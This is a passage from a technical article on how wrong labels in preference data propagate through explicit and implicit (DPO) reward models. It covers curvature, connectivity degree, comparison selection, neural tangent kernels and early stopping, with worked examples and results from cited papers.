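To even this out, Xie and colleagues divided each comparison's weight by the distance between its feature vectors, relative to a running average. Across four settings, with two language models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning and by 1 to 2 points overall, though a few chat and safety scores fell slightly. When they used the angle between the feature vectors instead of the distance in one setting, the overall gain disappeared. This fits the formula, in which the distance sets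 the size of the step.

Xie and colleagues didn't study wrong labels, but the same factor g‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ applies to them. An annotator who mixes up a refusal and a full answer moves the weights much further than one who misses a bug. Dividing by the distance ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ would limit the effect of the first error and magnify that of the second. Xie and colleagues justify their method for well-curated data, where a small distance usually reflects a real but subtle difference. In carelessly labelled data, annotators probably mislabel close pairs most often, so the method could do harm.

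### Explicit and implicit reward models

Everything so far concerns explicit reward models, which apply a reward head to a feature vector. DPO gives a different kind of score. An implicit reward model has no reward head, and its score is a log-probability ratio:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model in training assigns to response y, π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more likely. The labels train the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so a flipped comparison becomes what *PLC-DPO* (2026) calls "a direct gradient on the policy", where the policy is the language model.

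Razin and colleagues also derive the one-step rule for this case. They again hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only the last layer, which turns a representation into a probability for each possible next token. Up to terms of order η², the change in an unseen response's score is ηgβ² times the difference between two sums, one for the labelled winner minus one for the labelled loser. Each sum runs over every pairing of a token in the unseen response with a token in the labelled one. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations at those two positions, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2.

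The two kinds of model behave differently because of the coefficient. It is positive when the two tokens are identical, but it can be negative when they differ. It tends to be negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Training on one phrasing can therefore lower the score of another phrasing with the same meaning.

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with "yes" half the time, "certainly" 30% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and is then trained for one step on a comparison in which "yes" beat "no". Leaving out a common factor, the score of "yes" rises by 0.7 and that of "no" falls by 1.3. The scores of "certainly" and "nope", a word the model hardly ever uses here, both fall by 0.3, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Since they fall by the same amount, the step doesn't change how much better or worse "certainly" scores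 than "nope".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all training responses are one token long and the representations are fixed, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at one half, however long training runs. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if its features separate good responses from bad ones. In this restricted setting, the implicit model resembles a tabular model with tokens in place of responses, and no training label, correct or wrong, changes how it ranks two unseen tokens against each other.

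### Paraphrase, translation and change of subject

When responses are longer, the result can be worse than a tie. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 80 prompts that ask whether the reader agrees with a statement. The preferred responses agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the others disagreed ("My judgement: no"). They then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" against "I lean toward nope". They used four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained each three times.

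Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On the new wordings, the explicit models again had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts, which is much worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer agreement in the old wordings, but almost always preferred disagreement in the new ones.

All the labels in this experiment were correct, so it measures how far learning from correct labels generalizes. But the explicit model's update rule is the same whether a label is right or wrong. If the annotators had consistently marked disagreement as better, the explicit models would probably have carried that mistake over to every rewording.

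The differences are smaller on ordinary data. In a second experiment, the team trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased or translated the test responses. The team also tested the models on mathematics and code, which are further from the training data in subject.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
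| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones on every version of UltraFeedback, though their scores also fell by 6 to 11 percentage points when the wording or language changed. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. When trained on mathematics instead, both kinds scored 0.97 on held-out problems from the same dataset, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit ones 0.515.

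The team tested whether something other than wording could explain the gap. Its results count against the popular idea that implicit models have a harder job because they must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. The team used a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve: finding a route through a network that visits each point once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit ones, but produced no valid routes. The gap remained when the team removed the reference model from the implicit score, and when it based the explicit score on all the tokens of a response instead of the last one.

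Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though they control less for other causes. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit models fitted the training data but lost 3% in accuracy on average, and 7% at most, across five test settings that differed from training. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.4, while an explicit model of the same size averaged 70.0. The two models also had different starting points and training data, so the type of score may account for only part of the difference.

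A third type of reward model scores a response by the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when prompted with whether the response is correct. According to Razin and colleagues, its updates also depend mainly on internal representations, and it ranked the reworded agreement responses perfectly too.

### How much depends on fixed features

The one-step rule assumes that training doesn't change the feature vectors, but in practice training usually changes the whole network. Razin and colleagues note that the analysis then gives the same terms plus extra ones for the change in the features. These extra terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret.

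They trained every parameter in all their experiments, and the results still matched the predictions from fixed features, which is their evidence that these terms don't overturn the conclusions. In the agreement experiment, they also checked the features directly. For each language model, before any reward training, they found the reward head that best separated the training pairs. That head ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them for the others, so the features already contained the information needed to generalize to new wordings.

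This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The team measured accuracy after training and did not compare individual score changes with the formula. They also trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, and processed 32 comparisons at a time, so one wrong label contributed only 1/32 of the average gradient. The 0.44 in the worked example illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate for a real model.

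Some reward models keep their features fixed, so the rule applies to them without further justification. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) recommends training small reward models on stored feature vectors because this takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results for images and text using only a linear head on fixed features.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared training the whole network with keeping the features fixed, using 8,000 comparisons. Training the whole network gave higher accuracy on data like the training set, 66.1% against 62.2%. Fixed features did better on one unfamiliar test set, 68.8% against 65.1%, and the two were level on another. According to the paper, full training can overtake fixed features when there is much more data, so the largest reward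 models are the ones whose features are likely to change during training.

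## Why rarely compared features carry an error furthest

After full training, how much of an error remains depends on how many other comparisons involve the same features. As long as the feature vectors stay fixed, a reward head's weights settle where the pushes from the comparisons balance, as the tabular scores did.

### From one step to a fully fitted reward head

Let d be the feature vector of the first response in a comparison minus that of the second. The model predicts that the first response wins with probability p = σ(w · d), where w is the vector of weights. Developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to stop the weights from growing without limit. Training then converges when the total gradient from the comparisons cancels the gradient from the penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero.

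Now flip one label, on a comparison with feature difference d_train that the first response had won. The push along d_train changes from 1 − p to −p, a change of exactly 1, as in the tabular model. How far the weights then move depends on the curvature matrix,

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all training comparisons, d dᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of d, and I is the identity matrix. The weights change by about −H⁻¹d_train, so the gap between any two responses with feature difference d_test changes by about

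−d_testᵀ H⁻¹ d_train.

After a single training step, using the wrong label instead of the right one makes a difference of −η(d_test · d_train), where η is the learning rate. In full training, the matrix H⁻¹ replaces η, and it can be ten or a thousand times larger for some features than for others.

The formula is approximate because p shifts a little as the weights move. Oyarhoseini and colleagues point out that flipping a label does not directly change H, since H contains the features of the compared responses and not the outcome. Removing a comparison, however, removes its term from H, so they rescale the estimated effect, which amounts to dividing it by 1 − p(1 − p)dᵀH⁻¹d. The divisor is close to 1 when many other comparisons cover the same features.

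The tabular model is a special case. With one-hot features, the matrix d dᵀ for a comparison between responses i and j has 1 at (i, i) and (j, j), −1 at (i, j) and (j, i), and 0 elsewhere. Weighting these matrices by p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic function, and adding them up gives the graph Laplacian L. Without a penalty, the test-gap formula then becomes the voltage formula. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note the same reduction in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, for a version of H without the p(1 − p) weights.

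### Directions with large and small eigenvalues

An eigenvector of H is a fixed mix of features, such as "longer and slightly less accurate". Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on for their eigenvalues. The change in the test gap splits into one term per eigenvector:

−Σₖ (vₖ · d_test)(vₖ · d_train) / μₖ.

An error passes along direction vₖ only if both the mislabelled pair and the test pair differ in that direction, and the amount is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue

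μₖ = Σ p(1 − p)(vₖ · d)² + λ.

This eigenvalue is large when the responses in many comparisons differ along vₖ, especially if they differ a lot and the model gives each response a near-equal chance of being preferred.

Suppose 400 comparisons differ only by one unit of accuracy, 40 differ only by one unit of length, and all are near even odds. Each comparison contributes 0.25 to H, so without a penalty H is a diagonal matrix with entries of 100 for accuracy and 10 for length. Flipping one label on an accuracy comparison moves the accuracy weight by 1/100 = 0.01, while flipping one on a length comparison moves the length weight by 1/10 = 0.1. Two unseen responses that differ by five units of length then shift by 0.5 relative to each other, five times as far as the mislabelled pair. If they were evenly matched before, one now has a 62% chance of winning. An exact refit gives the same change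 in the length weight. If longer and shorter responses had won 20 comparisons each, one flip makes the record 21–19, and the fitted weight moves from 0 to ln(21/19) = 0.100.

A mistake about accuracy can also change the length weight more than the accuracy weight. Suppose an annotator compares a short accurate response with a long inaccurate one, where the two differ by one unit in each feature, and wrongly prefers the inaccurate one. Adding this comparison makes the accuracy weight about 0.01 lower and the length weight about 0.1 higher than they would be with the correct label. The wrong label could be explained by inaccuracy being good or by length being good. Because 400 other comparisons contradict the first explanation and only 40 bear on the second, most of the error goes into the length weight.

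Whether a feature counts as "rarely compared" also depends on the test pairs. Measuring length in half-units would double every length difference and quadruple the length entry of H, but the shift of 0.5 would stay the same. The number of comparisons matters, and so does how much the compared responses differ, relative to the differences between the responses the model will later score. Forty comparisons between responses five units apart would constrain the length weight as much as a thousand comparisons one unit apart, as long as the odds were still near even.

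A large feature difference between two responses usually makes the outcome of comparing them predictable. At a reward gap of 4, p(1 − p) is 0.018 instead of 0.25, so the comparison adds about a fourteenth as much curvature as an even one with the same feature difference. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) liken this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player. Their Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a model's weights, is the same as H apart from the penalty. Its inverse gives the chance variation in the fitted weights when every label follows the Bradley-Terry rule. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the accuracy weight and 0.32 for the length weight. One flip therefore moves the accuracy weight by a tenth of its standard deviation and the length weight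 by almost a third, so an error in a rarely compared feature is larger even relative to chance variation.

### What a penalty adds and costs

The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, which matters most for the eigenvalues to which the data contribute least. Suppose only one comparison has responses that differ in their use of headings, and they differ in nothing else. Without a penalty, the fitted weight on headings is infinite, like the gap of an isolated pair in a tabular model. With λ = 1, the weight is 0.40 or −0.40, depending on which response was preferred, so flipping the label changes it by 0.80. With λ = 10, flipping the label changes it by only 0.10.

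The penalty also shrinks correct preferences. With λ = 10, the length entry in the example rises from 10 to 20, so one flip moves the length weight by 0.05 instead of 0.1. But if people do slightly prefer longer answers, the fitted preference also falls to about half its proper size. The accuracy entry rises only from 100 to 110, so a true preference for accuracy keeps about 91% of its strength. For each eigenvector, the penalty shrinks the error and the signal by the same factor, μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the eigenvalue from the data alone. The penalty therefore makes length count for less in the total score without making the length weight more reliable. This helps when the rarely compared feature is irrelevant and does harm when the feature matters, such as whether an answer includes a necessary safety warning.

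### Error bounds for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues proved how close the fitted weights come to the true ones when the true reward is linear in known features and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule. Let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over n comparisons with k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ and true weights w* satisfy

√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w*)) ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

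Here C is a constant, B is the maximum allowed length of the weight vector, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest score the assumptions allow. In the quantity on the left, an error in a feature's weight counts more the more often the training comparisons differ in that feature. The quantity can therefore be small even when there is a large error in the weight of a feature in which the comparisons seldom differ.

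In this bound, λ is part of how the error is measured, not a penalty in the fit. If no comparison varied some feature, Σ alone would count any error in its weight as zero. Adding λI makes that error count, but it also adds the term λB² to the bound, because such a weight could be wrong by as much as the limit B allows. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ to (k + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms equal, so both shrink as the data grow.

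For the gap between two test responses, the bound is the right-hand side multiplied by √(d_testᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d_test). With the 400 and 40 comparisons and a negligible λ, the bound is √10, or about 3.2, times as loose for one unit of length as for one unit of accuracy, whereas a single flipped label has ten times the effect. The bound grows more slowly because it covers ordinary noise, in which many independent errors partly cancel. It doesn't cover labels that break the Bradley-Terry rule.

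Loose guarantees become a practical problem when someone selects the highest-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons are collected. A "pessimistic" method first subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with the score's uncertainty, and its loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also prove that, up to constant factors, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than the pessimistic one on problems where the data cover the best responses well.

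A pessimistic score has to measure uncertainty relative to a reference, because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first feature, so each response's reward looks extremely uncertain on its own. The difference between their rewards depends only on the weight on the second feature, which the comparisons estimate well. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. They note that the method does not carry over directly to a neural network. Keeping a chatbot close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning has a similar purpose, since its responses then stay near those that the comparisons covered.

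*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) extends the linear analysis to the chatbot trained on the scores. If the data cover the features well enough, the trained chatbot falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order 1/√n. According to the paper, good coverage also passes any consistent bias in the labels on to the finished chatbot, because such errors do not average out.

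### The connectivity degree

Zhu and colleagues measure error on the training distribution, but a developer cares about the responses that the model will score later. Pukdee and colleagues link the two with the connectivity degree. Take two reward models f and g of the kind being trained, and write Δf and Δg for the gaps that they assign to a pair of responses. The connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

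average of (Δf − Δg)² over training comparisons / average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs.

When the training comparisons cover the test pairs poorly, two reward models can nearly agree on all the training comparisons and still disagree widely on the test pairs. The training data don't show which model is right. The degree of coverage is 1 if the training and test pairs come from the same distribution.

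For a linear reward head, f − g is also a linear score, with weights u. The ratio becomes uᵀΣ_P u / uᵀΣ_Q u, where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the averages of d dᵀ over the training and test pairs. Its minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2). In the accuracy and length example, Σ_P = diag(0.909, 0.091). Suppose half the test pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and half by five units of length, so Σ_Q = diag(0.5, 12.5). The ratio is 1.8 for accuracy and 0.0073 for length, so the connectivity degree is 0.0073.

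In the tabular model, Pukdee and colleagues assume that all m responses are equally likely at test time and put the variance of f − g in the denominator. The degree is then m times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. For the four responses A to D, the degree is 0.78 for the path, 2 for the ring and 2.67 for the complete graph. These figures depend only on the pattern of comparisons, since the number of comparisons enters the error bound separately.

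The connectivity degree also limits the damage from one flipped label. The mean squared shift over the test pairs is at most

d_trainᵀ H⁻¹ d_train / (n c λ_conn),

where λ_conn is the connectivity degree and c is the smallest p(1 − p) among the training comparisons. This follows from the definition, since H is at least ncΣ_P. In the example, a flipped length label gives 0.1/(440 × 0.25 × 0.0073) = 0.125. The actual figure is the same, because half the test pairs move by 0.5 and the other half don't move.

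Pukdee and colleagues' own bound concerns ordinary sampling noise. If the true scores belong to the class of models being trained, all scores stay between −B and B, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean squared error in the test gaps is at most a constant times

(1/λ_conn) × (1/c_B) × (R + M√(log(2/δ)/n)).

R measures how flexible the class of models is by how well it can fit random signs on the training pairs. M is the largest possible loss, and c_B is the slope of the logistic function at the largest allowed gap, 2B. Halving the connectivity degree doubles the bound. For linear rewards, the squared error in Pukdee and colleagues' bound shrinks like 1/√n, which is slower than the 1/n in Zhu and colleagues' bound, but their result covers any class of models and applies to the test pairs.

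A small error in the gap between two responses leaves them in the right order if the true gap is large. Pukdee and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, this one on accuracy. For any threshold t, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose true gap is t or more, minus a term proportional to 1/(t²λ_conn). The bound guarantees good accuracy only when there are enough large gaps, which they call margins, and connectivity is high.

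The connectivity degree is a worst case over all pairs of models, so the errors it predicts may never arise. In an experiment with 16 synthetic items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the rejected responses. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

### Connectivity in four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues tried the measure on real data by training linear reward heads on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a strong reward model. The table gives averages over five runs.

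| Training data | Margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF heads had wider margins than the SHP head but were less accurate. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, because both datasets emphasise safety while the test pairs cover general instructions. Features that distinguish a good recipe from a bad one, for example, vary little when most comparisons are between a refusal and a harmful answer.

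SHP has the highest connectivity degree, higher even than UltraFeedback's own training data. This can happen because the degree measures how much the training responses differ in each direction, and responses compared in other sources can differ more than those in the test pairs. The UltraFeedback head was still more accurate, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its wider margins. Noisy labels may partly explain SHP's narrow margins. If forum users' votes are hard to predict from the text, the best fit keeps the predicted probabilities near 50% and the scores close together. High connectivity reduces the effect of any one wrong label on the weights, but the head still can't learn a preference that isn't in the labels.

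Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them. The Anthropic data have almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly wider margins, yet no better accuracy, although the accuracy gap between the two is within the margin of error. All four degrees are tiny. Even UltraFeedback's own comparisons score about 0.0009, where identical distributions would score 1. The features have 4,096 dimensions and the degree measures only the worst direction, so a very low minimum is unsurprising with 10,000 comparisons. The averages over the other directions could be much higher.

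The connectivity degree for a linear head is an upper limit for any more flexible model that includes it, because allowing more kinds of reward model adds more pairs f and g to the search for the worst case. A dataset that covers the test pairs poorly for a linear head on given features will therefore cover them no better for the more flexible model.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

The simplest remedy for a rarely compared feature is to collect more comparisons that vary it. In the example, forty more length comparisons would halve the effect of a flipped length label, but the same number of accuracy comparisons would not change it. Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of features. Zhu and colleagues propose finding the pair of responses with the largest dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d, which is the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

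Shen and colleagues instead choose a batch of comparisons that makes the determinant of the Fisher information as large as possible, a classical method called D-optimal design. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so adding a given amount to a small eigenvalue increases it more than adding the same amount to a large one. In the example, ten more length comparisons would raise the determinant from 1,000 to 1,250, while ten more accuracy comparisons would raise it only to 1,025. The method also avoids pairs whose outcome is obvious, because their p(1 − p) weights are small.

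The experiments compared eight ways of choosing comparisons, using responses from three language models and prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. A small neural network scored stored feature vectors, and the method used its last-layer features. D-optimal design, whether or not it counted the comparisons already collected, ranked the test responses best overall and varied least between runs. Choosing only pairs near even odds, or only pairs with the largest predicted gap, did worse.

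These experiments used existing reward models instead of human annotators, which leaves out a risk with people. A pair that is informative because few others resemble it has a large dᵀH⁻¹d, which is also how far a wrong label on it would move its own gap. If annotators find unusual pairs harder to judge, a method that selects those pairs will collect errors where they have the largest effect. Asking for several judgements on such pairs, or for several pairs that vary the same feature, would reduce this risk.

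Comparing responses to different prompts also varies more features. One language model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so their features differ little. A feature that is constant within a prompt, such as its topic, gains no curvature from comparing them. This does no harm in best-of-n selection, where all candidates share that feature's value, but a feature that varies only slightly within prompts keeps a small eigenvalue and still affects the choice.

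Sun and colleagues separately argue that if annotators make fewer mistakes when the true scores are further apart, pairing responses from different prompts should produce better labels, because it increases the difference in scores on average. They prove this when scores within a prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and the chance of a correct label rises with the gap at a diminishing rate. In simulations with 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts chose better responses in best-of-500 selection. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality, and it mostly vanished when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs were nearly as close in quality as pairs chosen to be similar.

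Shen and colleagues also found that comparisons across prompts improved every selection method. But in both papers, a simulated annotator's chance of making a mistake depends only on the score gap. A person deciding whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax may well make more mistakes than a simulated annotator would at the same gap, or have no opinion.

Many developers also widen the gap by drawing N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with either the worst or a random one of the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this has opposite effects on the two quantities in its accuracy bound, margin and connectivity. In the version the paper analyses, which draws the rejected response independently, the margins grow in proportion to N but connectivity falls. If the rejected response is random, the comparison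 graph approaches a star as N grows, with the top response joined to all the others. If it is the worst of its own N draws, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best and worst responses. For four equally likely responses in a tabular model, the connectivity degree is 2.67 for the complete graph, 1.33 for the star and 0 for the single edge.

When most comparisons pair a strong response with a weak one, middling responses are rarely compared with each other, so the data poorly cover the features that distinguish them. Each lopsided comparison also adds little curvature to the loss. Annotators should choose wrongly less often when the gap is wider, but a wrong choice shifts the model's rewards more because the other comparisons constrain them less.

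With synthetic data, large N gave higher accuracy when comparisons were few. From 8,192 comparisons upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, larger N again helped when comparisons were few, and 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 matched 8,192 with N = 2. The N = 2 option needed half as many generated responses but four times as many labels. Connectivity again fell as N rose, but small N never overtook large N. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that covering the whole range of responses mattered less than in the synthetic case because the test pairs were selective.

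They also changed which responses were available for comparison, keeping N at 4. Their analysis predicts that the margin between two responses grows faster when more of the generated responses fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the test is to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, probably because the test pairs correct solutions with plausible wrong ones and nearly all the added responses were better than the wrong ones.

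## What changes when the network learns its own features

With fixed feature vectors, an error spreads from one response to another through the inner product of their features. Most reward models also train the network that produces the features, so that inner product is no longer enough. A kernel takes its place. This is a function k(y, z) that gives how strongly training on response y moves the score of response z, and the one-step rule becomes

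Δr(z) = η · g · (k(z, y⁺) − k(z, y⁻)).

When the features are fixed, k(y, z) = ⟨h_y, h_z⟩. In the tabular model, k(y, z) is 1 if y and z are the same response and 0 otherwise.

### Choosing the kernel directly

Gaussian-process preference learning, which Chu and Ghahramani proposed in 2005, starts from a kernel and needs no feature vectors. Before it has any labels, the model treats the scores of any set of responses as a draw from a joint normal distribution with covariance k(y, z). Similar responses therefore tend to have similar scores. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, show that the gaps between scores have a kernel of their own:

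k_pref((u, v), (u′, v′)) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′).

This gives how strongly a comparison of u with v bears on the gap between u′ and v′.

Suppose k(y, z) = e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the two responses, and the only label prefers u to a very different response v. With standard normal noise, the fitted score gap is 0.92 in favour of u, and flipping the label changes that gap by 1.84. The flip also changes the score of a response z that nobody compared. Measured against a response unlike any of these, z's score changes by 0.56 if z is at distance 1 from u, by 0.12 at distance 2 and by 0.01 at distance 3.

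Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe nine models of this kind, including one that assumes perfectly consistent preferences and others that allow for errors. All nine model the scores with a Gaussian process but differ in how they link scores to labels. The assumed noise therefore determines how strongly a surprising label shifts the scores, and the kernel determines which scores shift.

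### The neural tangent kernel

Nobody chooses the kernel of a neural network, but it has one. The gradient ∇r(y) lists how much the score of y would change with each weight in the network. A small training step on one response changes another's score in proportion to the inner product of their gradients,

K(y, z) = ∇r(y) · ∇r(z),

which is the neural tangent kernel. Putting K in place of k in the one-step rule gives the effect of a wrong label on any response. The rule is now approximate, because the gradients themselves shift during the step.

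For a reward model with score w · h(x, y), the kernel has two parts:

K(y, z) = ⟨h_y, h_z⟩ + ⟨J_yᵀw, J_zᵀw⟩.

Here J_y contains the derivatives of the feature vector h_y with respect to the weights of the network below the reward head. The term ⟨h_y, h_z⟩ is the fixed-feature kernel, and the rest comes from changes in the features. If the reward head starts at zero, the rest also starts at zero, so the first step follows the fixed-feature rule exactly.

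*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) splits the kernel in this way for classifiers. It finds that how much the features change is proportional to the prediction error and also depends on the size of the classifier's weights. In a reward model the prediction error is g, which is close to 1 when a wrong label contradicts a confident ranking. Such a label therefore causes a large update to the features as well as to the reward head.

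### Which errors a network learns first

Training on one comparison also moves the gaps of the other training comparisons. The kernel values between the comparisons form a matrix, and each eigenvector is a pattern across comparisons, such as "the longer response wins". Its eigenvalue μ is large when the comparisons in the pattern reinforce one another. If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is squared error, t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η leave about e^(−ημt) of each pattern unlearned. Training therefore fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

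In this example, ten comparisons closely resemble each other, with a kernel value of 0.9 between any two and 1 between each and itself. Training aims for a reward gap of 1 in favour of the response labelled better. The pattern shared by all ten has an eigenvalue of 9.1, and every pattern of differences among them has an eigenvalue of 0.1, so the network learns the differences 91 times more slowly than the shared pattern. The table shows the reward gap in favour of the truly better response when one of the ten labels is wrong and when all ten are wrong. The unseen pair in the table has a kernel value of 0.9 with each of the ten.

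| | Early, at ηt = 0.5 | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label: the mislabelled pair | 0.70 | −1 |
| One wrong label: an unseen similar pair | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ten wrong labels: an unseen similar pair | −0.98 | −0.99 |

A single wrong label weakens the shared pattern by a fifth early in training, and this affects every similar pair. The rest of the error is specific to that comparison, and the network memorises it late. Its prediction for the mislabelled pair doesn't flip to match the wrong label until ηt is about 5.9, and by then its prediction for the unseen pair has stopped changing. When all ten labels are wrong, the error is the shared pattern, so the network learns it early and applies it to unseen pairs.

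*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* derives similar dynamics for preference optimisation, where inner products between examples determine how each example's margin changes. On average, reversing each label with probability ε multiplies the length of the training direction by 1 − 2ε without turning it. If one label in ten is wrong, ε is 0.1 and the factor is 0.8.

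### What early stopping does

Rarely compared features spread an error furthest only if training lasts long enough. While the weights are still moving, a flipped label shifts a weight by about (1 − e^(−ημt))/μ, where μ is now the curvature for that feature. The shift starts out close to ηt for every feature and approaches 1/μ only late in training. In the earlier example, 400 comparisons gave accuracy a curvature of 100, and 40 gave length a curvature of 10.

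| Training time ηt | Shift from a flipped accuracy label | Shift from a flipped length label | Accuracy preference learned | Length preference learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 99% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.086 | 100% | 86% |
| Full training | 0.010 | 0.100 | 100% | 100% |

Stopping training at ηt = 0.05 keeps nearly all of the labels' information about accuracy. It removes about 60% of the damage from a wrong length label, but also about 60% of any real preference about length. A penalty on the weights has the same tradeoff.

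Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that early stopping can remove memorised errors altogether. They assume that the inputs fall into tight clusters, each with one true label, and that only a limited share of the labels in any cluster is wrong. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, the limit is a quarter. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, stopped after a set number of steps, then predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. To fit the wrong labels, the weights must move much further from their starting point.

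Li and colleagues replaced labels on images of handwritten digits with random ones. Even at 50% corruption, a network whose training was stopped early matched the true labels of its training images almost perfectly. Neither the theorem nor the experiment involves comparisons or language models. The limit on errors per cluster also excludes the most worrying case, in which annotators make the same mistake on most pairs of one kind.

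Length is probably a pattern with a large eigenvalue in real reward models, since the two responses in nearly every pair differ in length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the correlation between length and reward grew from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of randomly swapped labels rose from zero to half.

### How far the kernel stays fixed

The argument about eigenvalues assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this holds in the limit of infinite network width. Real language models have finite width and start from pretrained weights, so whether their kernels stay constant is an empirical question.

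*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks. Where a fixed kernel could match the results of fine-tuning, it could often describe the course of training too. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that the kernel didn't always match those results. They propose penalizing the distance between the trained weights and the pretrained ones. For squared loss, they prove a limit on how far the network can then depart from its fixed-kernel approximation. The limit loosens as training goes on, and too strong a penalty makes the model perform worse.

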